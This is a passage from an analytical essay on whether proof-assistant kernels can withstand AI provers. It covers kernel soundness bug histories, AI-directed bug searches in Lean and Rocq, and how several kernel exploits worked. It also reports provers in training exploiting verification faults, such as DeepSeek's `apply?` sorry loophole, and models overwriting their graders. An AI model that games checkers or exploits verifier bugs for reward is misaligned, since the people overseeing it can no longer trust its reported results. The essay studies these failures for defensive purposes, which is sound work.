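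So q depends on the prover as well as the kernel. If a prover has failed n times, one can be 95% confident that its q is below about 3/n. Ten million failures are therefore compatible with a q of three in ten million, and at that rate at least one of the next hundred million attempts would almost certainly succeed. These failures are also weak evidence about the next prover, whose q may be thousands of times higher.

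Training can also raise q during the search. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, interacts with a checker's mistakes. In the first, any cheating comes from the model as it was before this training, while in the second, training amplifies the cheating. If the second account is right, the first successful cheat matters most, because the reward makes the model more likely to repeat it.

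### When an exploit costs less than a proof

In the search model, every attempt is an attack, but a prover can also look for an honest proof. Let H be the effort needed to find an honest proof of a statement and E the effort needed to find an exploit. If the prover aims only for acceptance and takes the easier route, it cheats when E < H.

Since a proof of `False` yields a proof of anything, the prover needs to spend E on finding an exploit only once. If it has k theorems to prove and an honest proof takes H on average, cheating takes less computing when E < kH, ignoring the small amount needed to adapt the exploit to each theorem. Suppose an exploit takes 10,000 hours of computing to find and an average honest proof takes 100. Cheating then takes less computing if there are more than 100 theorems, and a training run can easily include more than that.

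A more capable prover finds both proofs and exploits with less effort, so capability alone doesn't determine which it will choose. A prover that can prove a theorem in a minute has little reason to spend a week attacking the kernel for it. If the theorem is false, no honest proof exists and H is infinite. Whether the prover then gives up or looks for an exploit depends on how much it gains from acceptance. A recipient can make cheating less attractive by detecting exploits. If the recipient detects an exploit with probability r and the prover loses F when caught, the prover's expected loss from cheating rises from E to E + rF.

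Models in training don't necessarily compare how hard each route is. They repeat whatever has earned reward, so in practice the "easier" route is the one they find first, but the pattern is similar. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, models could overwrite the program that graded them. The models' early attempts failed and they went back to honest work, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward. In 2025 an AI prover from the company DeepSeek earned credit for an invalid proof through a flaw in the checking around Lean's kernel.

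### Does the argument apply to every checker?

The claim that every checker fails under enough optimization is false, at least if "checker" means a mathematical function. One counterexample is a checker for statements of the form "N is composite", meaning that N is a product of two smaller whole numbers. The certificate is a whole number d, and the checker accepts if d is greater than 1, less than N, and divides N exactly. For N = 7 the only candidates are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each leaves a remainder, so even a superhuman prover cannot find a certificate that the checker accepts.

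Checking a fully written-out proof is also decidable, so a kernel does a more complicated job of the same kind. Lean's kernel must also work out for itself whether two expressions are equal, and it may stop without an answer in a hard case. It then rejects the proof, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the kernel unsound.

A program can be proved correct without testing every input. If each rule derives only true statements from true statements, a one-step proof is safe, and adding another step to a safe proof keeps it safe, so proofs of every length are safe. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the power of formal proof to this kind of inductive structure. Another essay there, *subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, concludes that a proof can therefore rule out attacks that nobody has thought of.

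Broader arguments about optimization usually start from a premise that doesn't hold for proof checking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. It assumes that human preferences are too complex to write down, so any objective is slightly wrong. The rules of a logic, however, can be stated in full in a textbook. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the law depends on how the gap between goal and measure is distributed. Optimization is most likely to backfire when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are uncommon but not extremely rare. With a sound kernel, no accepted proof has such a gap, because every proof the kernel accepts is valid.

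The evidence from other AI checkers has a similar limit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) trained a model against an overly lenient checker. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the model's true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. But the paper presents this as a problem outside mathematics and code, and treats checkers in those two fields as exact. An ideal kernel is exact, but whether any particular kernel is exact remains in dispute.

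Rute questioned GasStationManager's view that there will always be bugs. If developers "do things right", Rute argued, only a small amount of heavily inspected code will be open to attack, and they can strengthen it with additional checkers and a formal proof of the kernel. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, another LessWrong essay, likewise blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort and saw no fundamental difficulty. Both claims are about what people could build, so a bug in a current kernel doesn't refute them.

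*Provably safe systems* (2023) predicts that malicious superhuman AI will very likely find the vulnerabilities in any system that lacks a proof of safety, and it proposes machine-checked proofs as the remedy. The prediction also applies to the kernel that checks those proofs, until someone proves the kernel's code correct.

### What the NIST theorem covers

One mathematical result seems to support the claim that any checker fails under enough optimization. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, a June 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports a proof that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A kernel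 is also a finite set of rules facing an adversary, which raises the question of whether the result applies to it.

It does not, because the proof assumes a sound checker from the beginning. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, defines a checker C(T, p) that returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every such checker there is some truth T for which no p makes it return 1. The argument, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, goes as follows:

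1. Choose a large number n. For each forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so T is true for infinitely many x.
3. Write a program that goes through all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts T for some x, and then outputs that x. The program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log n bits, so for large n it is much shorter than n.
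4. If this program ever output an x, a program shorter than n would have output x, and T would be false. The checker would have accepted a falsehood, which its definition rules out. So it never accepts T for any x, even though T is often true.

The conclusion is that a sound checker misses some truths. A guardrail that blocks only the prompts it can prove are forbidden will therefore let some forbidden prompts through. A kernel instead rejects whatever it can't verify, so some true statements never become theorems. This limits what people can prove but gives an attacker no way to get a false statement accepted.

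Even for guardrails, the theorem may not support the conclusion. The truths the checker misses are about the lengths of programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden, and a guardrail that blocked every prompt would be perfectly robust, though useless. Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. Human language is so ambiguous that attackers have endless ways to disguise a request. A kernel doesn't face this problem, because each certificate is written in a formal language and has exactly one reading.

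Incompleteness does affect the cost model, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. H is infinite for these statements, as it is for false ones. A developer who asks a prover to settle one has unknowingly set a task on which only an exploit can earn the reward.

### The ideal checker and the machine that runs it

So far, "checker" has mostly meant a function, but a recipient has to run that function on a computer. A stray electrical fault could in principle turn "reject" into "accept", so q is never zero for a physical checker. The search formula then approaches 1 as n grows, and the universal claim becomes true. The claim has little practical meaning, though, without an estimate of q. Suppose random errors turned a rejection into an acceptance once in 10^20 checks. A prover that submitted a billion false proofs would have about a one in 100 billion chance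 of success. If the recipient ran every check twice and the errors were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 10^31.

Repeatable faults are a much bigger worry because they can give the attacker the same result on every run, so repeating the check on the same system doesn't help. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a low-level string function in Lean, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports another in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. Neither is an error in the kernel's logic.

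Lean's software is public, so a prover can also test a billion certificates on its own copy and send the recipient only the one that works. The n in the formula then counts these private tests, so the recipient gains nothing by accepting only one submission. However, the prover can't use another machine to practise causing a random error in the recipient's hardware.

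## How often kernel bugs are found, by people and by AI

Nobody can directly measure how likely a kernel is to contain a fault, or how likely a prover is to reach it. The closest substitute is the record of soundness bugs in existing proof assistants. People found the older bugs through ordinary use and by reading code, and since early 2026 they have also used AI systems to search for bugs.

### The record before AI searches

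Paulson's list of soundness errors in Isabelle has about one a decade, in 2005, 2015 and 2025, and not all of them were in the kernel. He doesn't treat this as a guarantee, and wrote in his Machine Logic post about the Lean bug of July 2026 that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". The count also depends on what he includes. His list omits circular reasoning through multithreading, in which proofs that run in parallel end up relying on one another. Makarius Wenzel, who maintains Isabelle, took part in a mailing-list thread about that problem.

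Rocq's developers keep a much more detailed record. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, which still has the system's old name, covers stable releases since version 8.0 of 2004. The edition that came with version 8.20, in 2024, has 6 unfixed bugs and 49 fixed ones, which fall into these areas:

| Area | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Typing rules, including the check that recursion terminates | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
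| Universes, the levels that stop a type from containing itself | 7 |
| Built-in reading of fields from records | 3 |
| Fast evaluation of expressions | 19 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

The first four rows contain 21 bugs in twenty years, or about one a year. The rate is closer to three a year if all the bugs are counted, fixed or not. The largest group by far is in the machinery for fast evaluation, as one would expect if evaluators are the hard part of a large kernel. Rocq's separate checker leaves that machinery out, so its two unfixed bugs do not affect someone who rechecks a proof with the checker.

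Some of these bugs had been in the system for many years. In 2008, Bruno Barras found a mistake in the termination check that probably dated from the mid-1990s. In 2022, developers fixed a bug in the module system that had probably been there since version 7.4 in 2003. A single change on 23 May 2006 introduced two bugs, which developers fixed in 2011 and 2014. Part of a kernel can therefore go ten years without a reported bug and still contain one.

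HOL Light has a much better reputation. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) writes that it "has survived particularly intense audits", but Adams reported that earlier versions were also unsound.

Metamath's verifiers are simpler still, but they have also had bugs. There are more than a dozen of them, according to Metamath's website. *Strange behaviour of Metamath* (Gino, 2022) presents a faulty proof that the original program, metamath-exe, passed with its verify command, even though the same program's proof editor reported an error in it. *A curious bug in metamath-exe verification* (House) describes a worse case. A number in the proof was too large for the space the program had for it, so it wrapped round to a different number, and the program accepted a "proof" of an arbitrary statement in which the last step cited the statement itself. The fault was in the program, not in Metamath's rules.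 A verifier written in Python did not have the problem because Python's integers have no fixed size.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote another faulty verifier, in Go. In a September 2025 thread about the program, *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily [AI Progress Report]* (2025), Matthew House read the code and noticed that it never checked whether a proof used only its own hypotheses. A proof could take a hypothesis from another theorem and present it as a conclusion. Another participant suggested adding such cases to the common test suite, which evidently lacked them.

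### What a reported rate measures

These figures depend on how many people use a kernel as well as how many bugs it has, because a bug is recorded only after somebody runs into it, recognizes it and reports it. Suppose a kernel has 10 soundness bugs, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of noticing any particular one. With 1,000 users, the project gets about one report a year. With 100 users, the same kernel gets about one a decade. These numbers are invented, but they show that the tenfold difference between Rocq and Isabelle could arise without any difference in quality, so the figures don't establish that Isabelle is ten times as safe.

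New kernel features are another source of bugs. A participant in *What do you think of axioms?*, a thread on Coq's forum, recalled that two critical bugs turned up soon after the developers introduced primitive projections, a built-in way to read record fields. *Lean4Lean* likewise connects the soundness bugs in Lean 4 with features that Lean 3's kernel did not have. A project that rarely changes its kernel will probably report fewer bugs, and part of that is a real advantage, because unchanged code gains no new faults.

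The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look for them. Of the 17 entries on typing, modules and unfixed bugs in the Rocq list, Gaëtan Gilbert found or helped to find five, and Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Maxime Dénès found three each. If those three had done other work, the list might be less than half as long, with the same bugs still in the kernel. A Coq developer wrote in *Coq trusted kernel code size* that a serious change to the kernel's theory traditionally needs a peer-reviewed paper, and that a few people regularly scrutinize the code. The same developer called the module system "fuzzy" and template polymorphism, which lets one type definition work at several universe levels, "outright broken". Template polymorphism accounts for four of the list's fixed bugs.

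More testing does not make up for having too few people read the kernel's code. *Lean4Lean* points out that tests are better at catching frequent, minor bugs. Soundness bugs tend to come from errors the developer never thought of and so did not test for.

The Rocq list also gives a risk for most bugs, and the developers seem to have had mathematicians and engineers in mind when rating them. One bug is "unprobable by chance". Another requires code unlikely to appear in a plugin that isn't malicious. A memory fault is unlikely to do anything except crash the program "outside a deliberate attack". These ratings are sensible for such users, and they help explain why some known bugs stayed open for years. They don't apply to an adversarial prover, because all its attacks are deliberate. People mostly found the recorded bugs by chance or in code they happened to read, so the record gives a lower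 limit on the number of faults but little evidence of how many remain.

### Stérin's 72 hours

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to search proof checkers for soundness bugs. The search took about 72 hours and drew on experts' tips about where to look. It produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

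Proof checkers suit this kind of search unusually well. When an AI system reports a bug in ordinary software, a person often has to work out whether the bug is real, and many reports are mistaken. With a proof checker, the AI system can submit its proof of `False`, and the checker immediately accepts or rejects it. False alarms therefore take almost no effort to rule out, and anyone can run the file containing an accepted proof.

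If each of Stérin's seven proofs relies on a separate bug, Rocq's users would have taken about seven years to find that many at the old rate of about one a year. Two of the bugs listed under his name are in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that ensures recursive functions terminate. It does this by requiring each recursive call to receive a smaller piece of the original argument.

The first involves several functions that call one another. The guard checker looks for parameters that never change during the recursion, because it can apply looser rules to them. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues security flaws, reports in its advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* that the checker examined only the calls a function makes to itself. If function A only calls B, and B only calls A, the checker found no such calls and concluded that every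 parameter stays the same. A parameter could then grow undetected when A called B. This allowed a function that never terminates, which gives a number equal to its own successor and therefore a proof of `False`.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes the second bug, in which a recursive function passes itself to another function, which then calls it on a value that isn't smaller. The checker inspects the body of the other function and rejects the call if that function is an ordinary definition, but it didn't inspect the body if the function was itself recursive. Rocq's developers fixed both bugs in version 9.2.0.

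The first bug dates from version 8.20, so it was about a year and a half old in March 2026. The advisory for the second lists every earlier version as affected. Claude therefore found both recent bugs and at least one that people had missed for years.

The comparison between Rocq and Lean is much weaker than the score of seven to none suggests, because the expert tips were not equal across the systems. A good tip can eliminate most of the search. For example, someone who knows that the guard checker is fragile can direct the model straight to it. To separate the quality of the kernels from the quality of the tips, someone would have to test every kernel with equally good advice and the same computing time.

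There is also direct evidence that Stérin's search, which found no bugs in Lean, missed one. Jonathan Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the nested-type bug of July 2026 affects every release of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. The bug was therefore in the kernel when Stérin searched it. The search took three days and had just broken Rocq seven times, but it did not find this bug, which nobody used until four months later.

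### July to September 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs, #14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July in release 4.32.1 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*).

The bug was a missing check for free variables. To check a statement about every number n, a kernel temporarily introduces a placeholder for n, called a free variable, checks the rest, and removes the placeholder at the end. A finished definition or theorem must not contain a free variable, because the placeholder refers to nothing outside its context. Lean's kernel already enforced this for definitions and theorems, but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later computation. The fix applies the same requirement to them.

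To exploit #14484, a malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers judged that the bug created no new line of attack, and comparator was safe from it. Six days later they fixed #14576, the nested-type bug behind Kumar's Collatz "disproof". The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that comparator was vulnerable to this bug. In Brossard's timeline, Kiran Gopinathan reported the cause three days after Kumar published. The developers submitted a fix within an hour of the report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes.

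More fixes followed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, which lists twelve kernel-related changes, including the two from July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who was using the company's internal models, then made three reports. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* lists the fixes for these. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists the same three fixes again, so adding up the release notes would count them twice. The table below lists each fix under the release where it first appeared.

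| First fixed in | What was wrong, or what changed | Soundness bug? | Did it affect comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Leftover free variables in opaque values (#14484) | Yes | No |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested types (#14576) | Yes | Yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Level expressions that can turn out to mean "proposition" (#14613) | Yes | Yes |
| 4.33.0 | Names that clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types (#14616) | Yes | No |
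| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system (#14609) | Yes | No |
| 4.33.0 | More checks for free variables (#14607) | Possibly | No |
| 4.33.0 | Six other corrections and defensive checks | None known | None known |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Equality cache that depended on the order of questions (#14806) | Yes | Not stated |
| 4.33.1 | Test for whether a term is a proposition (#14807) | Yes | Not stated |
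| 4.33.1 | Reference counter that could overflow (#14838) | Yes, in the runtime | Not stated |
| 4.33.1 | Four defensive changes | No new kernel bug | Not stated |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | The three August soundness fixes again | Counted above | Counted above |

That makes eight confirmed soundness faults fixed in a month. At least two of them would have let a false theorem through comparator when it relied on Lean's kernel alone, and the true number is probably higher. Nanoda reads only exported certificates and accepted the false proof based on #14807, so that proof must have survived export. Comparator would presumably have replayed it through a kernel with the same fault.

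Lean's developers note that only deliberately constructed input triggers the three August bugs. Someone checking only their own work could have used the faulty kernel for decades without hitting one, which is consistent with how few soundness bugs people had reported.

The series also gives a measured bug density to compare with those assumed in the Poisson model. Six of the faults were in the kernel, leaving out those in the module system and the runtime. With de Moura's figure of 5,000 lines, that is 1.2 soundness bugs per 1,000 lines, counting only those that have been found. This is already above 1 per 1,000, the density at which a 5,000-line kernel had a 0.7% chance of being free of bugs. The optimistic rows, with 0.1 and 0.33 bugs per 1,000 lines, look wrong for Lean 4 as it stood in early 2026. They may still be right for HOL Light, because several of Lean's faults involved inductive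 types or universe levels, and HOL Light's kernel has neither.

### The equality cache

Bug #14806 is the most instructive of the August bugs because the rules of the logic were all correct and none of the kernel's individual answers was false.

A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. If a function takes a list of length 4 and is given a list of length 2 + 2, the kernel must recognize that these are the same type. Lean's kernel does this with a routine called `is_def_eq`. The routine is sound, meaning that it returns true only if the two expressions are equal. It is also incomplete, so it can return false for expressions that are equal.

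An incomplete equality test may not be transitive. It can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c when it compares them directly, even though they must be equal.

That alone is harmless. The trouble came from a cache. To save time, the kernel remembered its "yes" answers in a union-find structure, which sorts expressions into groups and merges two groups whenever the kernel learns that a member of one equals a member of the other. After the kernel had confirmed two neighbouring pairs, all three expressions were in one group, and the cache answered "yes" for the third pair as well:

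| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is v0 equal to v2? | No |
| 2 | Is v0 equal to v1? | Yes |
| 3 | Is v1 equal to v2? | Yes |
| 4 | Is v0 equal to v2? | Yes |

The last answer is correct, and the first is an ordinary failure to find a connection. Getting both is dangerous, because the answer to the same question then depends on what the kernel processed in between. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which is a function for doing induction and recursion over that type, along with rules for computing with it. A crafted input used the changing answers to make the recursor's type disagree with its computation rule. An OpenAI agent derived `False` from that disagreement in two different ways.

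The answer from one routine in Lean's kernel should have depended only on the two expressions, but it did not, and other code had relied on that property. The argument for small kernels relies on the same kind of assumption about the kernel as a whole, which Lean's kernel still satisfied.

The developers replaced the union-find structure with a plain cache that stores an answer for each exact pair. The kernel may now have to recompute some equalities, but question 4 can no longer get a different answer from question 1. They also fixed the next step in the chain, where the kernel had installed its generated recursors without rechecking them. It now checks the type of each recursor, and checks that every computation rule returns a result of the declared type. If an unknown fault produces a mismatched recursor, this second check should catch it.

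A developer testing `is_def_eq` on one pair of expressions at a time would never have found the fault, because it appears only in a sequence of calls where one is repeated. To find it by reading the code, a person has to keep in mind at once the incompleteness of one routine, the behaviour of the cache and the assumptions of the code for inductive types. People can do that, but it is slow, tiring work that few volunteer for.

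### Are the bugs running out?

Eight fixes in a month are not enough to tell how many bugs remain in Lean's kernel. Strong models may have found most of the bugs that people had left for years, in which case the kernel is close to the bug-free state de Moura predicted in March 2026, and the next model should find few more. Or many more bugs may remain, with each new generation of models finding some that the previous one could not.

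Jeremy Chen reported a bug in nanoda, and nanoda's author fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof happened to exploit both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner thought it more likely that stronger models able to find such bugs had become available, so several people found them at about the same time. Stérin found no bug in Lean in March, which also fits this explanation.

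The burst of bugs also fits a more ordinary explanation. Perhaps hardly anyone had searched Lean's kernel seriously before July, and the publicity after Kumar's "disproof" brought in more people, more computing and more tips. The developers were also looking harder. The August release includes several repairs close to the July bugs, such as more checks for free variables and more protection for nested types, which are the kind of repairs that come from reading the code around a known bug. On this explanation, a similar burst would have happened even if the models had not improved.

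Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by a company that works on the Monad blockchain, applies it to software bugs. Suppose there are N bugs. One search finds n₁ of them, a second finds n₂, and m₂ turn up in both. If the second search is a fair sample, the share of its bugs that the first had already found should be about the same as the share of all bugs that the first found:

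m₂ / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m₂.

If two searches find 6 and 5 bugs, with 3 in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found 8, so about 2 remain. If only 1 is in common, the estimated total rises to 30.

Category warns that the two samples may not be independent. This matters a great deal for AI searches because two models trained on similar text will tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of N too low. The calculation also leaves out any bug that neither model could find.

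The method cannot be used on Lean's summer anyway, because the developers fixed each bug before the next search began, and nobody can find a bug a second time after it is gone. A variant works with bugs that people remove as they go. If a search finds a share p of whatever is there, the first pass finds c₁ = pN and an equally good second pass finds c₂ = p(N − c₁). Dividing the second by the first gives c₂ / c₁ = 1 − p, and therefore

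N = c₁² / (c₁ − c₂).

Lean's developers fixed five soundness faults in releases up to 10 August and three more on 21 August. If these are treated as two equal search passes, the formula gives 25 / 2, or 12 to 13 faults in all, with 4 or 5 still unfound. This estimate is unreliable because the passes involved different people, different models and unknown amounts of computing. If Selsam's models were stronger than Hulin's, the chance of finding a given fault rose between the passes and the formula no longer holds. For a better estimate, a project would have to record the model, computing time and kernel version for every search, including the searches that found nothing.

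Such records would make it fairly easy to tell the two accounts apart. The most direct test is to give an older model and a newer one Lean's kernel as it was in March 2026, before any of these fixes, with the same tips and budget. If Claude Opus 4.6 finds the August bugs once it gets enough time, the burst came mainly from effort. If it keeps failing where a newer model succeeds quickly, capability made the difference, and finding no bugs with today's model is poor evidence that next year's will find none. The test requires that neither model has seen the bug reports, which gets harder to arrange as time passes.

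The age of newly found bugs would also help show how many remain. If most are in recently changed code, the old bugs are running out and the remaining problem is how to change a kernel safely. New bugs in code that several strong searches have already covered would be a bad sign. So far the evidence suggests that many old bugs remained in the summer of 2026, since #14576 was in every version of Lean 4 that people had used.

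Publication dates are a poor guide to how often kernel bugs are found. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* concerns a reporting failure that Jason Gross had found years earlier and the Rocq developers had already listed as unfixed. The Rocq advisories also name Brossard next to the original finder, which suggests that part of the apparent surge came from one person filing advisories for bugs that others had found.

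Some of Rocq's open bugs are more recent. In VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, credited to Yann Leray, the guard checker accepts a non-terminating function after an underlying type has changed. The demonstration derives a contradiction using two additional axioms, but these are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the fault lies in the checker. The developers had not yet merged a proposed fix. Gilbert found another bug: when a user turns off universe checking inside a module, the kernel never fully turns it back on, and Rocq's own report of a proof's assumptions shows nothing unusual. The bug's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), listed no fix in late August.

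The three August bugs appear to be the latest soundness bugs that anyone has publicly reported in Lean's kernel. The flaw that Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6 in September was outside the kernel. The few months without new reports since mid-September are mildly encouraging, given how many people now have access to stronger models than the ones used to find the summer's bugs. But there would also be no reports if searchers had moved on to other targets, or if someone had found an exploit and kept it secret.

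Isabelle and HOL Light are harder to judge because nobody appears to have published an AI-directed search of either that compares with Stérin's or Selsam's. The good records of these two provers come almost entirely from human use and audits, the same kind of evidence that made Lean's kernel look sound until July. If a strong model with good advice searched HOL Light's 500-line kernel for a few weeks and found no bugs, that would be the best evidence yet that a kernel's small size protects it.

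## What provers have done in training and in use

In the bug searches of 2026, people asked AI systems to break a kernel. Nobody asks this of a prover in training, which is rewarded when a proof passes, so any cheating has to arise from pursuing that reward. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. There are few public reports of this in formal proofs, and most concern a single fault in Lean's front end.

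### The `apply?` fault

DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the model's claimed solutions proved nothing. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems. Two others were for PutnamBench, a harder benchmark, and came from the model's smaller, 7-billion-parameter version.

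The solutions used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might help and suggests them. If none of them completes the proof, Lean fills the gap with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and normally warns that the theorem uses it. Lean also has a "synthetic" `sorry` for places where it has already reported an error, and it does not warn about those again. `apply?` left a synthetic `sorry` without reporting any error. When the proof also contained a mismatch between universe levels, the usual warning never appeared. The front end reported success, although no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way.

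The people who scored the benchmark had treated "no errors" as "proved", but the kernel had not accepted a false proof. Jason Rute, replying to GasStationManager in May 2025, wrote that DeepSeek's researchers had trusted the front end too much, and that the separate checking tool of the time couldn't have helped them. If Lean drops a theorem that fails, a tool that rechecks what is left finds nothing wrong. Rute proposed two further checks, one listing the axioms behind each theorem and one comparing the theorems before and after the prover's work.

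Comparator now does both. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that it covers the `apply?` fault, but a dropped theorem would be missing from the exported certificate, so comparator would have nothing to match against the trusted statement.

DeepSeek had published its solutions, so outsiders could read and rerun them. Lean users were discussing the exploit by 10 May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0. DeepSeek's researchers, who had used version 4.9.0, also reported it.

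The miniF2F case looks like an accident. The problem was to show that non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum at least as large as their count, which follows from a standard inequality between averages. According to GasStationManager, the `apply?` line was an attempt to prove that inequality and should have failed. Nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning, but Rute thought the model might have treated the line as a legitimate step, in which case it wrote an ordinary tactic in the wrong place and got credit for it.

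Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude more broadly that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three solutions can't establish this for every loophole, but they do show that a prover will use a loophole it can reach by writing one common word.

### An audit of compiled proofs

The fault kept producing invalid proofs after the fix. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang tested a method that adds a tree search to an existing prover without training it further. One component proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, another scores those steps, and a third writes complete Lean proofs that follow them. Each branch of the tree earns a reward that combines the score with the share of its proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`. The search returns more often to branches with high rewards.

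With 32 attempts allowed per problem, the search runs four rounds, opens four branches in each, and writes two proofs per branch. If one of the two proofs compiles, Lean gives the branch a score of 0.5, whether that proof is valid or exploits a fault.

Vamshi and Yang then listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter version had passed both compilation and a text search for `sorry`, yet depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that the placeholder stands for. The audit removed these from the results on PutnamBench's 659 problems:

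| Attempts per problem | Invalid proofs from plain sampling | Invalid proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Their evaluation environment used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the release with the fix, so the `apply?` fault was still exploitable. They link the invalid proofs to that earlier exploit.

Plain sampling with 32 attempts per problem comes to about 21,000 attempts, so 4 invalid proofs is a rate of roughly one in 5,000. With 128 attempts per problem, the rate is roughly one in 10,000. If the audit counted at most one proof per problem, the true rates are higher. In the search model from earlier, a prover with rates like these has a 60% to 85% chance of hitting the fault at least once in 10,000 attempts, and training runs are much longer than that.

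Tree search might well find more exploits than sampling, because a branch that gets credit for an invalid proof attracts further attempts. Vamshi and Yang decline to conclude that it does, and the numbers are small. If both methods were equally prone to exploits, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 8 about 5% of the time.

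With DeepSeek's model, invalid proofs alone would have given tree search an apparent advantage of 7 problems, and someone who skipped the audit could have mistaken this cheating for progress. Tree search produced a gain of almost the same size with a different prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, raising the number of solved problems from 18 to 26 at 32 attempts.

### How close provers have come to the kernel

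Other known cases also lie outside the kernel. GasStationManager found that 11 of the published miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another prover trained by reinforcement learning, used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code and therefore on Lean's compiler. In the one example GasStationManager describes examining, the tactic only counted the members of a small set. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of `False`, so a prover that habitually uses the tactic is regularly running code it could exploit.

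GasStationManager found these solutions with SafeVerify, a stricter checker. PutnamBench's leaderboard has used it for some submissions, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

A prover can also get undeserved credit for a valid proof if the benchmark problem is defective. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contained about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects, and in 398 cases a machine-checked result confirmed that something was wrong.

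One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its Lean version assumed that the sequence did not repeat with any period below N. That included 0, and every sequence trivially repeats after a shift of zero places, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption. A prover could therefore solve the problem in a few words, and even a perfect kernel would accept the proof.

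Some of the other defective statements are false. One problem in ProverBench swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so the resulting statement has no valid proof. If a training set included such a statement, a prover could earn the reward for it only by using an exploit.

No kernel bug is publicly known to have come from a prover in training. Stérin and Hulin were using AI to look for bugs. Selsam at OpenAI reported bugs in August, but it isn't publicly known whether all of them came from directed searches or whether some turned up when a model cheated in training.

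This absence is weak evidence about what provers can do. They had easier ways to get a reward than attacking the kernel, such as using a tactic whose failure went unreported. Developers are closing those routes with comparator and similar tools, so a prover trying to get a false statement accepted increasingly has only the kernel left to attack. A laboratory could also train a prover against a faulty kernel without realizing it, because an invalid proof that passes looks like any other success in the training records.

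### Would anyone notice?

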